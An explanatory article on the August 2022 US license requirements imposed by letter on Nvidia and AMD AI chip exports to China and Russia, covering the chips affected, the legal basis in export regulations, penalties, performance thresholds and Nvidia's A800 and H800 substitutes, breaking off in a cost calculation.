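# The August 2022 US letters restricting Nvidia and AMD AI chip sales to China

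## What changed for Nvidia and AMD in August 2022?

In late August 2022 the US government told two American chip designers, Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), that they needed a license to export their most powerful artificial intelligence chips to China and Russia. Until then, both companies could ship those chips to ordinary commercial customers in China without one. The government notified each company privately and made no public announcement. The requirement became public on 31 August, when Nvidia told its investors. On 7 October the Commerce Department published a regulation with similar limits for every exporter.

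The August measure legally required the companies to get a government license before exporting the chips, though newspapers called it a ban. A license requirement becomes a ban only if officials refuse permission or never answer. In practice the difference turned out to be small. In February 2024 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, acknowledged that the government had not granted the company a license to ship restricted products to China, as Fortune (2024) reported.

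### The chips and their Chinese buyers

The restricted products are AI accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve, and most of that work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor has at most dozens of cores that can each handle many kinds of task, while an accelerator has far more cores that are much simpler. Nvidia's A100 has more than 50 billion transistors in thousands of processing cores, according to SiliconANGLE (2022), so it can do many small multiplications at once. Nvidia advertised up to 20 times the performance of its previous data center chip.

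Large models need many accelerators. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 350 gigabytes. The largest version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes five chips just to hold the model. Training needs several times more memory, and a single A100 running at its peak speed would take about three decades to do the arithmetic that went into GPT-3. Buyers therefore divide the work among hundreds or thousands of accelerators, which have to keep exchanging partial results. When the exchange is slow, expensive chips sit idle. That is why chip-to-chip bandwidth, the amount of data an accelerator can exchange with other chips each second, matters along with raw speed, and why officials used both measures in the notice to Nvidia.

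Linking chips also lets buyers partly get around a restriction, since several weaker chips can be combined to match a stronger one. Reuters' *U.S. export ban on some advanced AI chips* quotes a former senior AMD employee in China who expected Chinese companies to continue the same research at greater cost and lower efficiency: "It just slows them down."

In mid-2022 Nvidia sold the A100 as a separate chip and inside complete systems such as its DGX computers, and it was finishing a successor, the H100. AMD's top accelerator was the MI250. Customers used such chips in large data centers to train models for self-driving cars, image recognition and voice assistants. The investment firm Fubon estimated that Nvidia had nearly 95% of the market and AMD the rest, according to an article carried by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The estimate is rough, since it leaves no share for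 other makers, but Nvidia's lead was not in doubt. The large buyers in China were "hyperscalers", companies such as Alibaba and Tencent that operate giant data centers.

In its quarterly report for the three months to 31 July 2022, Nvidia (2022) put its revenue from customers with billing addresses in China, including Hong Kong, at $1,602 million out of $6,704 million, or 24%. That figure includes chips for video games, and a billing address does not show where a product ends up. Fortune reported that Nvidia has put China's share of its data center sales at up to a quarter. Worldwide, data center revenue was $3.81 billion in the quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Sales to Chinese hyperscalers had already weakened before the US government restricted exports, which Nvidia blamed on economic conditions in China.

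AMD had much less at stake. It did not expect the requirement to have a material effect on its business, according to Reuters' *AMD says U.S. told it to stop shipping top AI chip* (2022).

### How export licensing works

Most goods can be exported from the United States without a license. An exporter needs one only when the rules restrict the item, the buyer or the purpose. The rules for civilian goods, and for "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses, are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

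Some goods need an export license because of their technical characteristics. BIS maintains the Commerce Control List, in which each entry has a code and a technical description, often with numerical thresholds. An exporter checks whether its product matches an entry and, if so, whether that entry requires a license for the destination country. The same chip may need a license for China but not for Germany. A product that matches no entry generally doesn't need a license on the basis of its technical characteristics.

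Other goods need a license because of who will receive them or how they will be used. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations, and a supplier may need a license to send a listed company even goods that it could sell freely to an unlisted company in the same country. Restricted uses include work on weapons of mass destruction and, for China, Russia and a few other countries, a "military end use", meaning a use that supports military items. The term "military end user" covers armed forces and the bodies that support such uses. An exporter cannot answer these questions from a product's data sheet and has to find out about its customer. Thea Kendler, then the BIS official in charge of export administration, told companies to do this in October 2022, in the *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022). She advised companies that find public signs of a sensitive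 project but cannot establish the details to ask BIS for guidance.

The notice to Nvidia mixed the two methods. Officials described the chips by their performance, much as BIS would in a control-list entry, but according to Nvidia they said the requirement would address the risk of the chips going to a military end use or military end user in China or Russia. The requirement nevertheless applied to every customer in both countries, including universities and video platforms. It bound only the company that had received the notice. Intel, which was bringing a competing product to market, said that no new export rules had appeared and that its business was unchanged, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Tumbles After New US Rule Threatens Chip Exports to China* (2022). *Trade Matters* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, traced the government's authority to section 744.21 of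 the EAR and noted that BIS rarely uses such letters.

US export controls cover know-how sent abroad as well as hardware. The notice to Nvidia covered the technology needed to support or develop the chips, and Nvidia relied on engineers and operations in China to complete the H100, its next flagship. The company therefore warned that it might not finish the H100 on time, a problem separate from the loss of Chinese customers.

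US licensing would matter less if Chinese buyers could buy elsewhere. *United States Announces Export Controls*, a legal commentary on the October regulation, says that every high-end chip has some direct or indirect connection to the United States, and that China made no substitutes of equal quality. Nvidia, however, told investors that even if licenses were granted, the slow and uncertain process could push Chinese customers toward suppliers in China, Europe and Israel.

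### Why officials were worried

China has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which BIS describes as seeking to eliminate the barriers between the country's military and its civilian research and commercial sectors. Licensing by end user depends on telling civilian buyers from military ones, and the policy makes both the buyer's assurances and the seller's checks less reliable. When the news broke, a Commerce Department spokesperson gave fusion as the reason for acting. According to the statement reproduced in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (McGregor, 2022), the government wanted to stop China from using US technology to modernize its military and commit human rights abuses.

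BIS was more specific about the military uses in October. Kendler said AI can make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and that armed forces can apply it to radar, signals intelligence, jamming and "cognitive" electronic warfare. She also named facial recognition for surveillance and the production of disinformation. She presented these as possible uses by an army or a police force, not as things Chinese forces had done with American chips. Some military uses overlap with civilian ones. South China Morning Post's *US officials order Nvidia to halt sales of top AI chips* gave the example of searching satellite images for weapons or bases, which is a form of image recognition, an ordinary commercial use of the A100.

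On 16 September 2022, three weeks after the notice to Nvidia, President Biden's national security advisor, Jake Sullivan, described a broader aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies he considered foundational, including the most advanced computing and memory chips. The previous "sliding scale" approach, under which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, was no longer good enough, he said. He also said the sanctions on Russia earlier that year proved that export controls could not only prevent transfers but also impose costs on an adversary and, over time, wear down its forces.

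The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, regarded Sullivan's speech as a major change of strategy. According to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), the United States had previously sought to block exports to China that were designed or likely to serve military purposes, or that would impair US ability to keep an advantage in commercial technologies with possible military applications. US policy already aimed to keep some advantage, and Sullivan changed how large it should be.

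Preventing diversion to the military and maximizing the US lead in computing can lead to different decisions on the same license application. Suppose a Chinese hospital group wants a few hundred A100s and can show convincingly that no soldier will ever use them. Granting the license would do little harm if the aim is to prevent diversion, but it would work against the aim of the largest possible lead, because any sale adds to China's stock of computing power. Nvidia reported only the diversion reason from its notice. In October, Kendler gave both reasons, presenting the new regulation as an application of Sullivan's approach while still citing military-civil fusion. Officials probably already had the wider aim in mind in August, but this is an inference from how few weeks separated the notice, the speech and the regulation.

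### The order of events

- **24 August 2022:** Nvidia forecasts revenue of $5.90 billion, plus or minus 2%, for its next quarter.
- **26 August:** The government notifies Nvidia of the license requirement, effective immediately.
- **31 August:** Nvidia discloses the notice in a Form 8-K, the report by which a US listed company tells investors of an important event between quarterly reports. AMD confirms that it has received a similar notice.
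- **1 September:** Nvidia discloses partial relief for its own development work, support and logistics.
- **7 October:** BIS releases a regulation that covers all exporters.
- **21 October:** The regulation's controls on advanced chips take effect.

In its results of 24 August, two days before the notice, Nvidia (2022) told investors to expect growth in data center sales to partly offset a decline in gaming. A week later it had to add that this forecast included about $400 million of potential sales to China that might now need a license.

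The relief of 1 September covered Nvidia's own operations. The government authorized the exports and transfers Nvidia needed to keep developing the H100 and allowed it to support US customers of the A100 until 1 March 2023, according to a filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. Nvidia could also keep handling orders and logistics for both chips through its Hong Kong facility. None of these permissions let it sell A100s to Chinese data centers. Bloomberg took the time limits and the lack of any license for Chinese customers as signs that Washington was determined to restrict access. Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 12% on 1 September.

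For the next five weeks, outsiders relied mostly on the companies' statements. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, later published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, says that the partial disclosure caused confusion and that the October regulation provided the complete picture. That regulation went well beyond the August notices, also covering chipmaking equipment and supercomputers. Its parts took effect on different days, with the chip controls starting two weeks after its release.

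The requirement in Nvidia's notice covered both China and Russia, but its commercial effect was almost entirely in China. Nvidia had paused direct sales to Russia between February and April 2022, and told investors in August that it had no customers there. AMD no longer sold to Russia either. Nvidia estimated that Russia had accounted for only about 2% of its sales to end customers in the previous financial year, when its products still reached the country through partners.

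## What is an is-informed letter, and what gives it legal force?

An is-informed letter is a notice in which BIS tells a named company that it needs a license for exports it could otherwise make without one. The name comes from the EAR, under which a company may need a license either because it knows of a risk in a sale or because BIS has informed it of one. The regulations give BIS several powers of this kind, each tied to a particular danger, such as nuclear weapons, missiles or foreign armed forces.

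Section 744.21 contains the power that deals with armed forces, and Lowenstein Sandler traced Nvidia's notice to it. Nvidia's own wording supports this. Its filing, quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2022), refers to products being "used in, or diverted to" military ends, and the regulation has almost the same phrase, "use in or diversion to". McPherson (2022), in *BIS "Individual" Notice Impose New Export Licensing Requirement on Certain NVIDIA Chips*, named the same section as the basis for AMD's notice too.

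### Section 744.21, step by step

BIS has amended the section several times since 2022, so the relevant version is the one in force in August 2022. It combines the full text from the Federal Register (2022) of 8 March with a new paragraph (a) from the Federal Register (2022) of 6 June.

Paragraph (a) is the ordinary rule, and exporters have to apply it themselves. For China, it requires a license only when the item appears on a special list attached to the regulations and the exporter has "knowledge" that it is intended, entirely or in part, for a military end use or military end user there. The rule is stricter for Russia and Belarus, where it covers every item under BIS's jurisdiction, so only the knowledge condition applies.

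According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024), knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, not just certainty, and officials can infer it when a company consciously disregards facts or willfully avoids them. So a seller can't protect itself by asking no questions. But a seller that checks its customer properly and finds no military connection does not need a license under paragraph (a), even if such a connection later comes to light.

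Paragraph (b) removes both conditions. BIS may inform a company that it needs a license for specific exports of "any item" if BIS finds an "unacceptable risk" that the item will serve a military end use or reach a military end user. The item doesn't have to be on the special list or anywhere on the Commerce Control List, and BIS's judgment of the risk takes the place of the exporter's knowledge.

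Suppose a video platform in Shenzhen orders 500 accelerators. Under paragraph (a), the seller looks up the chip on the special list and investigates the buyer. If it finds only an ordinary video business, it can ship. Once BIS has sent the seller a letter covering that chip and all of China, the seller needs a license even if the platform has never dealt with the army, because BIS has already decided that the risk is too high.

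The item list may have made little difference for some chips. In an April rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) added 17 control-list entries to that list, including 3A991, which covers many electronic components that fall outside the stricter entries. A seller therefore already needed a license to send a 3A991 chip to a customer in China that it knew to be military. For these chips, the letter extended the requirement to customers with no known military connection.

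Section 744.21(b) does not define an "unacceptable" risk or require BIS to show the company its evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus Under the Export Administration* (2022), issued a few weeks after the chip letters, set a stricter test. It allows individual notices about foreign parties only if BIS has reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that they act against US interests. Section 744.21(b) has no such wording. Its main limits are that the risk must be a military one in a named country and that the notice must concern "specific exports", a phrase that fits awkwardly with a notice covering every customer in China.

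### Who can send a letter, and how

BIS can inform exporters under paragraph (b) by individual notice to a company, by amending the EAR in the Federal Register, or by publishing a separate notification there. Only the individual notice can stay private. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration must give that notice or direct someone else to give it. If the notice is oral, BIS must follow up within two working days with a written notice signed by the deputy or a designee.

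BIS needs broader agreement to name a foreign organization publicly than to send a letter. The same paragraph allows Chinese organizations to be put on a Military End-User List, but a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, makes the decision. A listed organization can ask the committee in writing to remove it and must explain why it is not a military end user. Section 744.21 gives American companies no similar procedure for asking BIS to withdraw a letter.

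The regulation also does not specify how BIS chooses whom to notify. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Sec Raimondo Oversight Chip Controls* (November 2022), lawmakers asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo how BIS identified recipients and whether a technology had to be on the Chinese market, or about to reach it, before a letter could cover it. They also asked for documents showing the legal authority for the process.

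A letter can take effect at once, even for goods already on their way. When BIS published tighter military rules in 2020, it let shipments that were en route on 29 June continue under the old terms if they were completed before 27 July. The EAR have no such grace period for the recipient of an individual notice, who must stop the shipment where it is and get a license before continuing. Any covered chip in transit to a Chinese customer when Nvidia received its notice would have had to stop, unless the notice made an exception.

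The EAR contain "license exceptions", which let companies make certain exports without applying for the license they would otherwise need. But section 744.21 allows only parts of one exception, for shipments to the US government's own personnel and agencies.

### How BIS judges an application

In August 2022 the section set a "presumption of denial" for China, which means officials refuse an application by default unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. For Russia and Belarus it set a stricter "policy of denial", with an exception for basic food and medicine.

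However, these standards do not clearly cover every application that follows a letter. The presumption applies to exports "described in paragraph (a)" and to any other licensed export destined for a military end use or end user. The section gives no standard for a company that has received a letter under paragraph (b) and wants to supply a civilian university. That standard comes from the letter itself, which, according to BIS's 2024 guidance, specifies the exports it covers, how to apply, and the policy by which officials will review applications. Two companies could in principle receive letters with different review policies, and competitors would have no published text to consult.

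Few companies applied for licenses under the military rules even before BIS adopted the presumption of denial in 2020. In the rule that introduced the presumption, BIS reported receiving only two or three applications a year for China, Russia and Venezuela combined, and thought this was because applications were likely to be refused.

Later amendments have kept the central wording of paragraph (b). The December 2024 text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, still refers to "any item" and an "unacceptable risk", and the presumption of denial for China remains. The clearest difference is that in August 2022 the risk had to concern a military end use or end user in China, whereas the later text also covers Chinese military end users in other countries. BIS made that change on 15 September 2022, less than three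 weeks after it notified Nvidia.

### What counts as military

A product has a "military end use" if it becomes part of an item on the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of arms and related goods, or in certain Commerce Control List entries for less sensitive military equipment. A product also qualifies if it supports or contributes to the development, production, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of such an item. An accelerator inside a missile would qualify, and so would one in an ordinary data center that engineers use to design the missile.

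BIS broadened the second half of that definition in 2020. It had previously referred to the "use" of military items, which the EAR define as a list of activities joined by "and". BIS replaced that term with the separate activities so that any one of them would be enough. Helping to repair a military radar now meets the definition even if the supplier doesn't help install or operate it.

A "military end user" can be a country's armed services, national guard or national police. Government intelligence and reconnaissance organizations also count, except for military-intelligence bodies, which have been under a separate and broader rule since 2021. The definition also covers any person or entity "whose actions or functions are intended to support" military end uses, so a private company or a university laboratory can qualify.

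That last category is the hardest for a chip seller to judge. Suppose a Chinese cloud company rents computing time to thousands of businesses and to one institute that designs naval guns. The definition sets no threshold for how much military business makes the company a military end user. When BIS extended the China rule from military uses to military users in 2020, it told exporters they would need to be more diligent because of the country's widespread civil-military integration. With a letter, the government makes that judgment instead of the company, but the restriction also covers customers with no military connection.

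### From weapons controls to chips

The idea behind these letters goes back to the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which President George H. W. Bush started in 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, to keep American goods out of nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programs. Weapons builders can use pumps, valves and computers that no control list mentions. The initiative therefore introduced "catch-all" controls, which required a license for an otherwise unrestricted product if the exporter knew it was for such a program or the government had told the exporter that it was. Telling exporters let officials act on intelligence that a seller could not have had.

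A warning to one exporter doesn't stop the foreign buyer from going to another supplier who has not received one. In February 1997 the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, addressed this by issuing a public warning. In its *Entity List* (1997), the bureau used its existing power to inform exporters "individually or through amendment" of the regulations, and notified them all at once by amendment. The first list had a single entry, Ben Gurion University in Israel, and covered only computers within a certain performance range. The bureau added more organizations that year, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Entity List* (1997) described the list as one of foreign end users involved in proliferation.

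The Entity List, now one of the main US tools against Chinese technology companies, began as a published form of the is-informed notice. In September 2022, BIS explained that after sending a company an individual notice about a foreign party, it might add that party to the Entity List. This would extend the license requirement to all exporters and create "an equal playing field" between them and the company that had received the notice.

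By 2008 the wording of the weapons provisions had become inconsistent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made four of them consistent in *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR*, which also stated that the powers covered items outside the Commerce Control List. The same rule introduced the duty to halt goods in transit. BIS had first proposed the rule for public comment and received one response, which included the objection that the transit provision was unnecessary. BIS kept the provision, partly because it gave a company with goods at sea a way to apply for a license.

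BIS added controls on military customers separately. In June 2007, it first required licenses for certain goods intended for military end use in China, citing a lack of transparency as the country built up its forces. It added Russia in September 2014, after the occupation of Crimea, and Venezuela two months later. For all three countries, the 2020 rule lengthened the item list and introduced the presumption of denial.

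In January 2021, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) listed all nine is-informed provisions, including new ones, in one place and applied the duty to halt goods in transit to each of them. Section 744.21(b) was among the nine. The rule also let BIS send individual notices about sales that might end up with a company on the Entity List, for instance through an unlisted front company. BIS could therefore write to Nvidia and AMD nineteen months later without amending any regulation.

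### The statute behind the regulation

The EAR get their legal authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Act's licensing powers appear in the U.S. Code section *Authority of the President* and the section that follows it. The President must control exports to carry out the Act's policies, and the Secretary of Commerce does the work in consultation with other departments. The Secretary may set up processes to inform persons, "either individually by specific notice" or by amending a regulation or order, that they need a BIS license to export. Congress therefore expressly approved the individual letter, so a company would have trouble arguing that BIS lacked authority to use this method.

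The "unacceptable risk" condition comes from the regulation, which BIS wrote and can change, and does not appear in this passage of ECRA. BIS created new grounds for individual notices in January 2021 and September 2022, and in 2025 it based chip letters on another provision, section 744.23(b). The same list of powers in ECRA includes keeping the public "appropriately apprised of changes in policy, regulations, and procedures", but the word "appropriately" leaves the government much room to decide what to announce and when.

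ECRA also exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Under that law, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and waits before the final rule takes effect. People harmed by a decision can normally sue, and a judge can set aside an arbitrary decision. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* removes both protections from functions under ECRA, except for penalty hearings. BIS may still ask for comments, as it did on the January 2021 rule. The exemption does not cover the Freedom of Information Act, although ECRA has its own confidentiality provision.

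The exemption Congress enacted in 2018 had a precedent in the older Export Administration Act, which kept most export decisions away from ordinary judicial review, according to a legal study published by the National Academies. The study argued for more review, at least on questions that judges can answer without making foreign policy, and said this would not endanger national security. After the older act expired in 1994, the government continued its controls under emergency powers. In the 1997 Entity List rule, officials had to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act's exception for military and foreign affairs. ECRA restored the exemption to permanent export control law.

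A company can still sue, for example by arguing that BIS went beyond its legal authority altogether, but that is much harder to prove than that a decision was unreasonable. FedEx made this argument in a lawsuit over its liability for customers' illegal exports. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case on 8 July 2022, seven weeks before the chip letters, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

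Congress has somewhat more oversight of published rules than of letters. Before amending the EAR, the President must notify one committee in each chamber and explain the reasons. An individual letter applies the existing regulations rather than amending them, so this requirement does not appear to cover it.

### What happens to a company that ignores a letter

BIS treats a breach of an is-informed letter like a breach of any other license requirement. Under the *Penalties* section of the U.S. Code, a person who willfully breaks the rules faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million, and an individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years.

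Civil penalties do not require willfulness, and the court in the FedEx case confirmed that BIS can hold companies liable for violations they were unaware of. The statute sets the maximum civil penalty at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount rises with inflation and reached $374,474 in January 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. For expensive hardware, twice the transaction value is the larger amount, so a company that shipped $10 million worth of accelerators without the license could owe $20 million. BIS can also revoke a company's existing licenses or bar it from exporting controlled goods, which could cost a global chip supplier far more than any fine.

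The exception to ECRA's exemption from ordinary procedure is that the government must give notice and offer a hearing on the record before imposing a civil penalty. This is of little use to a company that thinks a letter is mistaken, because the hearing is available only after the government accuses the company of a violation. To contest the letter this way, the company would have to ship first and risk the penalty.

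A letter binds only the company that receives it, but ECRA also forbids aiding or abetting a violation, so other firms can be liable for helping that company break it. The appeals court rejected FedEx's argument that aiding or abetting requires a guilty state of mind. A freight company carrying unlicensed chips could therefore be liable.

### BIS's softer notices

The 2024 guidance distinguishes four kinds of private notice that BIS sends companies. Only the is-informed letter creates a license requirement by itself.

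| Notice | What BIS tells the company | What BIS expects it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier list letter | Certain foreign parties have sent goods to destinations or users of concern | Look for warning signs in any deal with those parties and resolve them before shipping |
| Project Guardian request | It should watch for a particular party, or for inquiries about a particular item | Refuse or suspend a matching order and contact the local enforcement office |
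| Red flag letter | An existing customer may have illegally passed on the same type of item | Resolve the concern before filling another order, or else decline it or apply for a license |
| Is-informed letter | Certain exports need a license | Apply for a license and wait for approval |

A red flag letter matters legally because it alerts the exporter to a concern, whereas a license requirement under section 744.21(b) applies regardless of what the exporter knows. After reading a red flag letter, the company can no longer plausibly claim that it had no reason for suspicion. It may still ship without a license if it investigates and finds a good explanation, though under the guidance it should keep detailed records of how it reached that conclusion. If it ships without resolving the concern, BIS will treat the warning as an aggravating factor in any later enforcement case. Voluntarily giving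 BIS information in response to a Project Guardian request can reduce a later penalty, even for unrelated conduct.

With an is-informed letter, evidence that a customer has no links to the army can only support the license application.

Most of the guidance concerns goods that reach Russia through other countries, and BIS began sending the supplier lists described in it only in March 2024. The guidance is therefore more useful for understanding what an is-informed letter does than for identifying the full range of notices BIS was sending in August 2022.

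### How common are the letters?

Lawyers have given different accounts of how often BIS sends is-informed letters. In September 2022, Lowenstein Sandler thought that BIS rarely used them, and McPherson called the power a "less well-known aspect" of the agency's authority. A year later, Nancy Fischer, a trade lawyer at Pillsbury, said that BIS was sending them more often, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* (2025) also described "increasing use" of the letters and similar tools in recent years.

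The simplest reading of the dates is that the letters were unusual in 2022 and became more common afterwards, which would reconcile these accounts. But lawyers mainly see their own clients' letters and those that become public. A publicly traded company such as Nvidia has to tell investors when a letter threatens hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, while a privately owned manufacturer has little reason to disclose a letter about a single customer.

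## Which chips did the letters cover, and which could still be sold?

Nvidia did not publish its letter, so the best account of the scope is the one it gave investors. In its quarterly report, Nvidia listed the following as needing a license for China, including Hong Kong, and for Russia:

- the A100 and the forthcoming H100
- the A100X, a card that combines an A100 with a processor for network traffic
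- DGX computers and any other systems that contain an A100 or H100
- any future Nvidia chip that reaches thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100" for both peak performance and chip-to-chip bandwidth, and any system that contains such a chip
- technology to support or develop these products

The letter named existing Nvidia products and set a performance test for chips the company had not yet designed. Without the test, Nvidia could have sold a successor to the A100 under a new name. Existing chips that the letter did not name, such as the less powerful A30, were not subject to the new requirement.

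The entry for systems mattered because many buyers want a complete computer, such as the DGX A100, which contains eight linked A100s. Restricting only chips sold separately would have achieved little. Until officials authorized the H100's development on 1 September, the entry for technology meant Nvidia could need a license even to send a design file to an engineer in Shanghai.

The requirement depended on where the chips were exported, so a Chinese company could still rent time on A100s in a data center outside China. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. GPU Export Restrictions Hit AMD, China's Tech Giants*, citing Reuters, mentioned Amazon's and Google's cloud services as one way for Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to keep using such hardware.

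### AMD's chips

AMD disclosed much less. According to Reuters (2022), the company said that new license requirements prevented it from shipping the MI250 to China, and that it believed the older MI100 was not affected. Two sources told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that AMD had informed its Chinese operations that the requirement also covered the MI250X, a slightly faster version of the MI250. According to Tom's Hardware, Nikkei also reported that AMD could still sell the MI210 without a license.

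The MI210 is roughly half of an MI250, with half the memory and 104 compute units (the blocks of circuits that do the arithmetic) instead of 208. AMD therefore already had a current product below the limit, although a buyer would need about twice as many to do the same work.

AMD did not say whether its letter, like Nvidia's, included a test for future chips. The letter probably did, since officials wrote to both companies at about the same time and for the same purpose. AMD also said it "believes" the MI100 was unaffected, which suggests it was comparing the chip with a description, because a list of products would have settled the question.

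### Companies that received no letter

Other chip designers, including Intel, could keep selling to China as before, even if their products matched the A100. The requirement also did not apply to Chinese designers, several of which had their chips made by TSMC in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware, some of these chips, including Biren's BR100 and Baidu's Kunlun II, could compete with the A100. Nvidia warned investors that the requirement might put it at a disadvantage against competitors that did not face it.

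The letters also did not bind computer makers, which build Nvidia or AMD accelerators into servers. A questioner at the October briefing on the new regulation told BIS that these companies had received no letters. Kendler would not comment on whether BIS had sent any letters, but confirmed that 21 October would be the last day to ship computers containing the chips to China without a license.

### A chip had to reach both thresholds

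According to Nvidia, a future chip needed a license only if it matched the A100 in both chip-to-chip bandwidth and peak performance, the most operations a chip can do each second. A chip that fell short on either measure could still go to China without a license.

Nobody published the letters' exact thresholds. The nearest public guide is the October 2022 regulation, which, as Kendler explained, applied to chips that can both perform 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and exchange 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, and 16 bits are usually precise enough for training AI models.

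The October figures fit Nvidia's description well. Each second, an A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations and exchanges 600 gigabytes, which puts it 4% above the speed threshold and exactly at the bandwidth threshold. The figures also fit AMD's account of its own products. But the letters may have used somewhat different numbers. The slowest chip known to need a license did 312 trillion operations a second, and the fastest that AMD thought exempt did about 185 trillion, so officials could have set the speed threshold anywhere between the two.

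The table applies the October thresholds to the makers' advertised specifications.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | At least 300 trillion? | At least 600 gigabytes? | License needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 600 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | about 1,000 | 900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI250 | 362 | up to 800 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
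| AMD MI100 | 185 | 276 | No | No | No |
| AMD MI210 | 181 | 300 | No | No | No |
| Nvidia A30 | 165 | 200 | No | No | No |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 | 400 | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia H800 | about 1,000 | 400 | Yes | No | No |

The bandwidth column counts traffic in both directions over the makers' dedicated links, which Nvidia calls NVLink and AMD calls Infinity Fabric. Also including the chips' ordinary connection to the rest of the computer would not change any of the results.

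Requiring both features excluded products that officials had less reason to worry about. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that went on sale in October 2022, can do about 330 trillion 16-bit operations a second. It has no dedicated links to other cards, so it is poorly suited to systems that train very large models. A restriction based on speed alone would have reached gaming cards. The chips inside network switches, by contrast, move enormous amounts of data but do almost no AI arithmetic.

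The choice of 16-bit arithmetic also mattered because physical simulations, including those used to design weapons, often need 64-bit numbers. The MI210 is more than twice as fast as the A100 in 64-bit arithmetic, but if Nikkei's report was right, only the A100 needed a license. Tom's Hardware concluded that officials were more concerned about AI than about conventional supercomputing. That fits the products covered, although the government's stated reason was military use in general. The October regulation dealt with supercomputers separately.

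A chip designer can get around a test with two conditions by failing only one of them. It can keep the feature its customers value more and reduce the other.

### From the A30 to the A800 and H800

Nvidia told investors in August that it would try to meet Chinese customers' needs with products outside the requirement. At first, these were chips it already made. Tom's Hardware suggested the A30, but noted that it was considerably slower than the A100 and harder to combine in large numbers. By the figures in the table, a buyer would need almost two A30s to match one A100's arithmetic speed, and the links between them would be a third as fast as those between A100s.

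Nvidia adapted the H100 by reducing its bandwidth and left its 16-bit arithmetic unchanged. The same article had predicted that Nvidia would have little room to adapt the chip, because even a cut-down version would probably outperform the A100 and so need a license. That would have been true if the license test had been based on speed alone.

The first result was the A800, which Nvidia announced in November 2022. It matched the A100's arithmetic speed, but its links to other chips carried 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Nvidia said that the chip met the government's test and that customers could not program it to exceed the limit. It also said that production had begun soon after the August letter, in the quarter that ended in October. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* reported that sales of alternative products in China largely offset the revenue lost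 to the restrictions that quarter.

In March 2023 Nvidia confirmed that it had adapted the H100 in the same way to make the H800, which also had 400 gigabytes a second of bandwidth, less than half of the H100's 900. Nvidia said the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800.

On the October figures, Nvidia could have brought the A100 below the limit by cutting its arithmetic speed by 4% and leaving the links alone. The company did not explain why it slowed the links instead. One possible reason is that it was unsure which speed officials would use, since it also advertises 624 trillion operations a second for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. Nvidia had less choice with the H100, because getting below 300 trillion would have meant giving up about 70% of its speed, which would have made the chip no better than an A100.

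AMD had less business in China to protect and did not follow Nvidia. Fortune (2024) contrasted Nvidia's immediate response with AMD's silence about any new AI processor for the Chinese market. By early 2024 AMD had a product designed for China, which people familiar with it called the MI309, but the rules had become stricter.

### What the slower links cost a buyer

Lim (2024) wrote in *Nvidia's China sales are down to a 'mid-single-digit percentage'* that Nvidia's compliant chips offered the same advanced capabilities as the restricted ones. That was nearly true for jobs that fit on one chip, such as running a small model for users, because the links between chips hardly matter. The links matter more for training a large model because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

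A rough calculation shows the size of the loss. Suppose a buyer trains a model the size of GPT-3 and divides each of its layers among the eight chips in a server. The training text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each chip does about 1.4 billion operations per layer and sends about 172 kilobytes of partial results to the others. Assume that the chips reach half of their peak speed, that the links work at their full advertised rate, and that no chip calculates while it is exchanging data. The times per token and layer, in millionths of a second, are then:

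| Chip | Calculating | Exchanging data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8.7 | 0.6 | 9.3 |
| A800 | 8.7 | 0.9 | 9.6 |
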